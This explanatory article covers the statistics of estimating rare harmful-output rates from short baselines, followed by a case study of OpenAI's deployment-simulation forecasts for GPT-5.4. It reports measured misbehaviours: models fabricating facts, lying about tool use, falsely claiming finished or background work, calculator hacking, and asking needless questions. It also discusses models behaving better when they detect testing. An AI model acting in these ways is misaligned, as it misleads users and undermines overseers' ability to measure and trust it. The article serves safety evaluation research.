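# Estimating rates of rare harmful behaviour from short baseline periods

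## What a count of rare events can show

Before they release a large language model, developers try to estimate how often it will behave harmfully in public use. Harmful behaviour here ranges from assisting with self-harm to falsely claiming to have searched the web, and it is rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, their automated graders flagged each of fifteen kinds in fewer than 100 of every 100,000 replies. A popular chatbot that misbehaved in 100 of every 100,000 replies would still do so 10,000 times in ten million. Developers have to estimate such rates from a limited sample, often collected over a few weeks. Engineers looking for dangerous road junctions, forecasters of hurricane landfalls and officials watching for vaccine reactions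 have the same difficulty.

Take a model that gave no harmful answer in 10,000 test conversations. What may its developer say about the next 10 million?

The *rate* of a behaviour is the number of events divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of opportunities for the event. Exposure is measured in assistant turns (single replies by the model) for a chat model, tasks for an agent, and years for hurricanes. Rates for chat models are usually given as events per 100,000 assistant turns. A *baseline period* is the stretch of time or traffic from which someone estimates a rate before applying it to a later period. In the example, the baseline period is the 10,000 test conversations, each of which contains one answer to keep the arithmetic simple.

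An estimated rate can miss the true one because of *sampling noise*, the variation in a count that chance alone produces while the true rate stays fixed. Run the same test twice on the same model and the counts will differ. A larger sample shrinks this noise. It does nothing about *bias*, the part of the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects. If the test conversations are politer than real ones, another million polite conversations will not help. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, gives a general reason to expect bias in safety tests, namely that a deployed model meets a much wider range of requests than evaluators can put to it in the laboratory. (Rates also drift as users, prompts and tools change, which limits how far back a baseline can reach.)

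### Precision depends on events

If every turn has the same probability p of being harmful, and the turns are independent of one another, then the number K of harmful turns among N follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The mean of K is Np and its variance is Np(1 − p). When N is large and p is tiny, only the product λ = Np matters, and the binomial becomes practically identical to the Poisson distribution,

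P(K = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

whose mean and variance both equal λ. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, for instance, a sample of 200,000 turns has λ = 10 and a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. A developer who counts 7 events and another who counts 13 may well be testing the same model.

The estimated rate is K/N. Since the developer knows N exactly, all the noise comes from K. Dividing the standard deviation of K by its mean gives the relative standard error of the rate, √((1 − p)/(Np)), which for small p is very nearly 1/√(Np). Nobody knows p, so in practice the observed count stands in for Np and the relative standard error becomes

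1/√K

In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) begin with the same relation for computer simulation. The relative error for a single run is √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks. They point out that plain sampling of a very rare event will more often than not give an estimate of exactly zero.

| Events | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as multiples of the observed rate | Turns needed on average at 5 per 100,000 |
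|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.6 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 | 2,000,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.10 | 8,000,000 |

Halving the error in an estimated rate takes four times as many events. One event shows little more than that the behaviour is possible. With four events, the true rate may still be as low as a quarter of the observed rate or more than double it.

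The length of the baseline period does not enter the formula for relative standard error. Williams and colleagues drew about 200,000 conversations from the deployment of GPT-5 over three months in 2025, and about 700,000 from that of GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026. For a behaviour with a true rate of 5 per 100,000, the three-month sample would yield about 10 events and the two-week sample about 35, with relative standard errors of 32% and 17%. The two-week sample is therefore the better baseline as far as sampling noise is concerned. Whether a sample is large also depends on how rare the behaviour is. In 700,000 turns, a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 produces about 2,100 events and a relative standard error of 2%, while one that occurs 3 times per 100,000 produces 21 events and an error of 22%.

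### Zero events

With no events the expression 1/√K has no value, and K/N is zero, which is an unsafe figure to plan with. The usual way out is to look for the largest true rate at which a clean record would still be reasonably likely. The chance that N independent turns all pass without an event is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/N

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

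If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000. At that rate, the next 10 million conversations would contain 3,000 harmful answers. The test is therefore compatible with anything from none to about 3,000, provided that those conversations resemble the ones tested. The 95% means that if the true rate were 30 per 100,000 or higher, a test of this size would find no harmful answers at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability requires stating which rates were plausible before the test.

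A clean record can be weak evidence, which is easiest to see when there is a known rate to compare it with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an older medical example about contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients to make tissue show up on a scan. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. An agent as risky as the old one would get through 167 patients without a reaction 78% of the time, so the clean record is hardly evidence that the new agent is safer.

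The rule also shows how large a test a claim requires: bounding a rate at one in a million takes three million clean turns. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and say that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to contain it. By the Poisson formula, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

Readers can easily mistake a bound of this kind for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes regulatory guidance under which companies use 3/N to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial recorded and that were found only after the drug went on sale. The review warns that the assigned frequency can exceed the real one, because 3/N is large whenever the trial was small, even if the side effect is very rare.

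The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who meet a zero to check how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients the trial followed and for how long. With language models, a human or automated auditor may need several examples of a new misbehaviour before recognising it as one. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 falls below 10 with a probability of 0.5%, so the smallest rate the audit could reliably detect was 20 in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. If a single example had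 been enough, the same calculation would have given about 0.8 per 100,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that ten examples always suffice, which counting cannot test.

### Intervals and point estimates

The interval most textbooks teach, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice for rare events. Its width is zero when no events are observed, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage is erratic at higher counts too. With a true rate of 0.005, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time when the sample size is 591, but 79.2% when it is 592. A large sample does not by itself prevent this, because the problem depends on the expected count, which is about 3 in that example. A test of 60,000 turns for a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 has the same expected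 count and the same problem.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which many authors call "exact", is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have that probability. For 10 events in 200,000 turns, it runs from 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. For zero events, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves (1 − p)^N = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/N. The rule of three gives 3/N because it puts the whole 5% on one side. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but they are wide as a result. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and advise against using it in practice unless the analyst strictly needs that guarantee. They add that other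 exact methods do better even then.

The Jeffreys method comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst begins with a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in, and then updates it. The Jeffreys prior for a proportion is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. After K events in N trials the updated distribution is Beta(K + 1/2, N − K + 1/2), and its mean is

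(K + 1/2)/(N + 1)

The Jeffreys estimate adds half an event and half a non-event to the data. With 10 events in 200,000 turns, this changes the estimate only slightly, from 5 to 5.25 per 100,000. With no events, the whole estimate comes from the added half event: 0.5/200,001, or 0.25 per 100,000. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same sample reaches up to 1.8 per 100,000, so quoting the Jeffreys estimate alone would make the rate seem much better known than it is. The Jeffreys distribution also gives a 95% interval, which ends at about 2.5/N for zero events in N turns. Brown and colleagues consider that limit too low and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson one.

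Williams and colleagues compare forecast and observed rates by dividing the larger by the smaller, and they also score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Both calculations break down if a rate is exactly zero, so they use the Jeffreys estimate, whose added half event keeps the rate above zero. The half event also introduces a small artefact, because two samples with no events get different estimates if their sizes differ. A clean sample of 200,000 turns gives 0.25 per 100,000 and a clean sample of 700,000 gives 0.07, a difference of a factor of 3.5.

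The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives (K + 1)/(N + 2), twice the Jeffreys figure when there are no events. After the 10,000 clean conversations, the plain ratio predicts no harmful answers in the next 10 million, the Jeffreys estimate predicts 500 and the uniform prior predicts 1,000. Winkler and colleagues conclude that priors of this sort are not really uninformative when the count is zero, and they would rather analysts state what they know. For the contrast agent, they choose a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as large. After the 167 clean patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the upper 95% point is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

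Such a large gain from so little data is somewhat suspicious. The estimate has fallen to a seventh of the old agent's risk, even though the old agent would produce the same record most of the time. It falls so far because the chosen prior puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero, and 167 patients are too few to show whether the risk is really that low. A developer who starts from a predecessor's rate faces the same danger. An honestly chosen prior is persuasive only if the analyst publishes it with the count and the exposure, so that others can redo the calculation with their own priors.

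### Forecasting a future count

An interval for the rate is not yet a forecast. Next month's count will vary because the developer does not know the rate exactly, and it would scatter around its mean even if the developer did. Suppose the baseline holds K events in N turns and the forecast covers M turns. The expected count is KM/N. Ordinary Poisson scatter contributes a variance of KM/N, and uncertainty about the rate contributes K(M/N)². Adding them and dividing by the square of the expected count gives

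(relative error of the forecast)² ≈ 1/K + 1/(KM/N)

so that the events in the baseline and the events expected in the future enter on equal terms.

If 10 events occur in 200,000 turns, a forecast of the count in the next 200,000 has a relative error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or 45%, compared with 32% for the estimated rate alone. The Jeffreys interval for the expected count runs from about 5 to 18, while the 95% range for the count that will actually occur is 3 to 21. A developer who then observes 4 events, or 20, has no good reason to say the model has changed. Winkler and colleagues argue that such forecasts should use the whole distribution of the rate rather than a single figure. If the rate has a beta distribution, the future count has a beta-binomial distribution.

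When the future exposure is much larger than the baseline, the second term is close to zero. For example, ten events in 200,000 turns imply 500 in the next 10 million, with a squared relative error of 0.1 + 0.002. Almost all the uncertainty about a large release therefore comes from the small number of events in the baseline, and a larger release does not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

### Events that come in groups

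All of these formulas assume independent events. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) make this assumption explicitly in *The First Positive* for a blood test on newborn babies, where it is reasonable because one baby's result has little bearing on the next. It is less reasonable for conversations with a chatbot, because a user who has found a wording that gets past the model's refusals will probably use it again and may pass it on.

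The cost of such grouping follows from a short calculation. Suppose that incidents occur at random, with a Poisson mean of μ, and that each incident brings m harmful turns, where m varies from one to the next. The total then has a mean of μ × E(m) and a variance of μ × E(m²), E standing for the average. For independent events the variance would equal the mean. The ratio of the two is the variance inflation factor:

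VIF = E(m²)/E(m)

An analyst can estimate the variance inflation factor (VIF) from a sample by summing the squares of the group sizes and dividing by the total number of events, K. The relative standard error is then √(VIF/K).

Suppose a grader flags 100 turns, with 20 users accounting for one each and eight users for ten each. The inflation factor is (20 × 1² + 8 × 10²)/100 = 8.2, so the relative standard error is 29%, compared with 10% from the simple formula. The 100 events give about as precise an estimate as 12 independent events would. That is fewer than the 28 users involved because most of the total depends on how many heavy users the sample happened to include.

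Grouping weakens a count of zero in the same way. If the 10,000 test conversations came from 500 people with twenty conversations each, and if a person's way of writing either always provokes the harmful answer or never does, then the test effectively has 500 trials, and the upper bound rises from 30 per 100,000 to 600 per 100,000. Real behaviour will lie between this case and full independence. Sample design can reduce grouping. In the work of Williams and colleagues, graders label only the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation, so one long conversation cannot contribute several flagged turns. However, the same user may still appear in several conversations, and several users may share a prompt.

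### Errors of the grader

Nobody can read 700,000 conversations, so developers count harmful outputs with a *grader*, an automated classifier (usually a language model) that labels each output as harmful or not. Graders make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, even a very small error rate can greatly distort the count.

Smith and colleagues met this problem when the daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a disorder thought to affect one in 250,000 newborns. The screening programme had already tested about 13,000 newborns without a single positive result. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder. If it gave one false positive per 13,000 tests, the probability that she had it was 4.9%, and at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 it was 1.7%. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy. The 13,000 tests without a false positive could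 not rule out an error rate high enough to make a positive result probably wrong.

The quantity underneath is the chance that the test, or the grader, reports a positive at all:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is 5 per 100,000, and the grader catches all of them but has a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000, so it judges 99.99% of harmless outputs correctly. In 100,000 turns, it would flag all 5 harmful outputs and about 10 of the 99,995 harmless ones. The apparent rate would be 15 per 100,000, three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the flags would be false. With a sensitivity of 80%, the apparent rate would be 14 per 100,000, which is closer to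 the true rate only because the grader misses one in five harmful outputs.

This error is a bias, so more data does not remove it. Eight million turns would yield about 1,200 flags and a relative standard error of 3%, but the estimate would still be three times too high. Relative changes also look smaller than they are. If a new model halves the true rate from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 turns, the apparent rate falls only 17%, from 15 to 12.5.

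If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

It is hard to measure a grader's error rates precisely enough to correct a count for them. If a grader misses no harmful outputs, flags 15 outputs per 100,000, and has a false-positive rate somewhere between 8 and 12 per 100,000, the true rate could be anything from 3 to 7 per 100,000. Measuring a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000 to within 10% takes about 100 false positives, and so about a million outputs already known to be harmless. Having people read the flagged outputs takes less work, since there would be only 30 in 200,000 turns. This removes the false positives, as far as the readers are reliable, but does not find the harmful outputs that the grader missed.

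Williams and colleagues state that their rates are the outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they have validated but which may be imperfect. They use the same grader before and after release, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, because any constant error affects both rates. But a constant error can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the forecast is 2.5 per 100,000 and the true rate turns out to be 5, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2. If the grader adds 10 false positives per 100,000 to each figure, the rates become 12.5 and 15, and the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of only 1.2.

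## GPT-5.4: rates forecast from earlier traffic and rates observed after release

A developer that has kept conversations with its current model can replay them with the next model before releasing it. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of twenty ways, then counted the same behaviours in real conversations after release. This is the fullest published test of such a forecast. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2, would have done about as well.

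### Replaying old conversations

The procedure has five steps.

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. For each message it keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
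4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each kind and counts the flagged replies. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two sets of rates.

For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from a sample of about 200,000 conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. A different choice of weeks might have given better forecasts. The replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would have reacted to the new model's answer or how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

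Both the forecasts and the outcomes describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The team used conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excluded employees, enterprise customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. If a model misbehaved mainly when reading uploaded documents, the forecast and the outcome would both miss it and could still agree.

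The main advantage of real prefixes is that they look like real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would bias the measured rate downwards. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether various transcripts came from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. This suggests that replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from real ones.

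### What the graders counted

Eleven of the twenty categories cover content that OpenAI forbids. They are sexual content, sexual content involving minors, harassment, hate, extremism, graphic violence, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, unsafe assistance with self-harm, replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs ("mental health"), and replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot ("emotional reliance").

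Most of the other nine categories concern honesty. A model may lie about its tools, for instance by inventing a search result. It may also fabricate facts, conceal uncertainty, or falsely claim to have finished a task, to be working in the background, or to have had experiences in the physical world. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. In *confirmation hacking*, it asks needless questions instead of doing the task. The last category, evaluation awareness, covers replies in which the model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested.

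GPT-5 Thinking was the grader throughout. For the nine categories of misaligned behaviour, it also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it replies. For example, a fabricated fact counts only if the chain of thought indicates that the model knew it was false. The measured rate would therefore fall if a model stopped writing down that it knew, even if it were no more honest.

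### Forecasts from March and from April

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release. However, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the launch on 5 March. The measurement period also suggests a 5 March release, since it was due to start seven days after release and started on 12 March. The one-day discrepancy does little harm to the test, because the conversations used to check the forecasts had not yet taken place on 6 March.

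The team then made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after the launch. The measurement period had ended on 26 March, but the team states that none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The registry shows when the forecasts were fixed, but readers have to take the team's word that nobody had looked at the outcomes by then.

After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes. One concerned Challenging Prompts, a rival method that uses prompts on which earlier models had failed. The other was that the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The published results use the April forecasts with both corrections. They are a fair test of the improved replay, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

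OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, estimated rates for eleven categories of forbidden content. The observed rates were higher than the estimates in ten of them. For harassment, the estimate was 46.6 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 63.4. The corresponding figures were 47.1 and 110.2 for sexual content, and 9.6 and 32.1 for emotional reliance. The median error across the eleven categories was a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the April forecasts. The card also showed a lower rate for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2 in eight categories, but the later measurements showed a lower rate in only two of those eight.

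Some of this may reflect a change in measurement between the two documents. The card gives GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content as 59.5 per 100,000, while the paper gives it as 88.7. Even so, the estimates were weak support for OpenAI's conclusion that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. Several rates later doubled or tripled. It is hard to say whether that contradicts the conclusion, because OpenAI did not state how large an increase would count as very significant.

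### How close the April forecasts came

The table gives all twenty rates per 100,000 assistant turns, from highest to lowest in GPT-5.4. The last two columns show the multiplicative error (the larger rate divided by the smaller) for the simulated forecast and for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of previous rate |
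|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
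| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
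| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Fifteen of the twenty forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were underestimates. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5 across the whole series of releases, with tail errors that can be roughly ten times larger.

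Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Over the three releases, which make 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But observed rates vary so widely, from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, that someone who knew only which behaviours are common and which are rare would produce forecasts that correlate strongly with the outcomes. Across the table's twenty rows, the correlation with GPT-5.4's observed rates is 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's observed rates.

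### Comparison with the previous model's rate

The registered test asked whether the simulated forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and K events in N turns, the loss per turn is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

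If q = K/N is the observed rate, and both rates are small, the loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by approximately

q ln(q/p) − q + p

Forecasting half the true rate q therefore incurs a penalty of q(ln 2 − 1/2), or about 0.19q. This is proportional to q, so the penalty for a factor-of-two error is 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 as for one that occurs 3 times per 100,000.

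The simulated forecast had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The team used a sign-flip test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If neither method is better, each category's difference in loss could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are about a million ways to assign signs to twenty categories, and the test calculates the share that favour the simulation at least as much as the actual result does. That share was 66% (p = 0.66), which gives no support to the claim that simulation does better.

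The test could not have detected a modest advantage either, because a few common behaviours dominate it. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about four-fifths of the total absolute difference in loss. A single figure can also change the result substantially, as the copying error shows. In an earlier version of the paper that includes the count of wins at each stage, Williams and colleagues report that the April forecasts won 12 of 20 categories with p = 0.20 before the corrections. Correcting the miscopied figure from 74 to 267.7 accounts for the whole rise to p = 0.66. The March forecasts had won 11 of 20, with p = 0.64.

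The simulated forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to a fixed bias in the replay, which mostly hurts forecasts for behaviours whose rates stay about the same. They also note that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's.

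The result of 8 out of 11 is encouraging, because developers most need to know about large changes, but the comparison favours the simulation. It covers only categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so the previous rate was bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. A developer can't know before release which categories these will be, but can see where the simulated rate differs from the old one by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.4 had eight such categories. The simulated forecast was closer than the old rate in four of them (lying about tools, confirmation hacking, evaluation awareness and violent wrongdoing) and further off in the other four (fabricated facts, calculator hacking, harassment and claims of real-world experiences). Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, but they give little reason to trust a large predicted change.

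Public accounts omit this weakness. In its summary, OpenAI compares the simulation with the previous rate only for the categories that changed by a factor of 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, but leaves out the comparison with the previous model's rate. The 92% comes from 13 large changes in forbidden content across three releases.

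### Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking

The method's strongest result is for lying about tools. GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 turns, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and the observed rate was 207. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 3.2. If the replay covered about 200,000 prefixes, the forecast came from roughly 400 flagged replies and had a relative standard error of 5%, or about 10 per 100,000. The forecast missed by 9 per 100,000, which is within one standard error. This is a success for the method because nothing in GPT-5.2's own record indicated that the rate would triple.

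For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 322. The previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. Sampling noise cannot explain the forecast's error. On the same assumption about the size of the replay, the forecast came from about 250 flagged replies, which gives a 95% range of roughly 112 to 143 per 100,000. The replay was more than large enough to measure the rate among replayed conversations, but that rate was less than half the rate in real use.

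The observed figure may also be partly wrong. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that its procedure for removing personal details from conversations produces false positives in this category, and that the problem affects GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to different degrees. If so, some of the 322 would be measurement errors, and fabricated facts would be a poor category for judging either method.

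The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The rate was 11 per 100,000 by GPT-5.2, and the forecast from the replay was a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four cases in 200,000 replies, so the forecast was noisy, but the noise is far too small to explain the error. Three cases in 200,000 replies give a 95% upper limit of about 4.4 per 100,000, and at the rate later observed the replay should have produced about 70 cases.

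### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after the release. The model and the prefixes are then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must come from the environment, apart from sampling noise. They call this the *environment fidelity* error. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes with its replies to GPT-5.2's. Here the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations differ, which isolates the effect of *prefix shift*. The two effects multiply:

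forecast / observed rate = (replay on GPT-5.4 prefixes / observed rate) × (replay on GPT-5.2 prefixes / replay on GPT-5.4 prefixes)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of the prefixes. Because the two are multiplied, an error in one can offset an error in the other. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors. A close match, such as the one for lying about tools, therefore does not prove that the replay was realistic.

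The largest errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Even if the old prefixes accounted for the maximum factor of 2.5, the environment lowered the forecast rate by a factor of at least 8.

More data would not have corrected this error. Replaying 20 million prefixes would have given a very precise estimate of the rate of calculator hacking in the simulated environment, but that rate would still have been far below 35.2. The error is a bias in the sense used in the previous section, and the usual standard error formulas do not measure it.

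The team suspects that the main cause was that the replay generated its replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search returns different results from one month to the next and a file that the model could once open may be gone. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so it may well be especially sensitive to how the replay handles that tool, although the paper does not trace the mechanism. A commenter on the forum post in which Williams and colleagues announced the study suggested that models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or something else unexpected happens, and thinks this is why they mention it less often in the replay than in real use.

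The team considers it good news that environment errors dominate, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems reasonable for a release much like the last one. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are neighbouring models in one series, and the team warns that its results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what a model can do. If a new model gains an ability that attracts new kinds of request, the old prefixes will not contain those requests, and better replay will not add them.

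### New kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues can forecast the rate of a known behaviour because a grader for it exists. For unknown behaviours, they rely on the detection threshold from the previous section, which is 2.86 per 100,000 for a sample of 700,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 instances, and the team assumes that its audit always finds a new kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times. With a sample of 200,000, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000.

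The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Concluding that there was none above the threshold requires assuming that the audit had perfect recall. If it detected only half of all instances and still had to detect ten, the expected number of instances would have to be 40, and the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it never flagged some behaviour as wrong, no sample would be large enough. The evidence for good recall is a single retrospective audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1, which found calculator hacking, at that time the most frequent misaligned behaviour the team tracked. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited.

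An audit before release is further limited because it can search only simulated replies. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 prefixes would have contained three or four examples, too few for auditors to be sure of noticing it, even though its real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about twelve times the threshold. A simulated environment that suppresses a behaviour makes it harder to discover and also lowers its forecast rate. For behaviours with a grader, OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000.

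### From the pilot to GPT-5.5

Three members of the team, Williams, Raymond and Carroll, described an earlier form of the method, called production evaluations, on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. OpenAI then piloted the method in the GPT-5.4 system card, mainly to check for worrying deteriorations. The team first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes on 21 April 2026, two days before the GPT-5.5 card came out.

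For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. The GPT-5.5 system card is more cautious than its predecessor, calling the procedure experimental and warning of "sometimes significant biases". As evidence, it compares GPT-5.4's observed rates with the rates from replaying GPT-5.4 on the same conversations, which isolates the effect of the replay environment.

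The estimate of 56 is hard to interpret without that comparison. It would suggest an improvement relative to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 63.4, but a worsening relative to the 36.5 that the replay had given for GPT-5.4. It is safer to compare both models' replies to the same prefixes in the same environment, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

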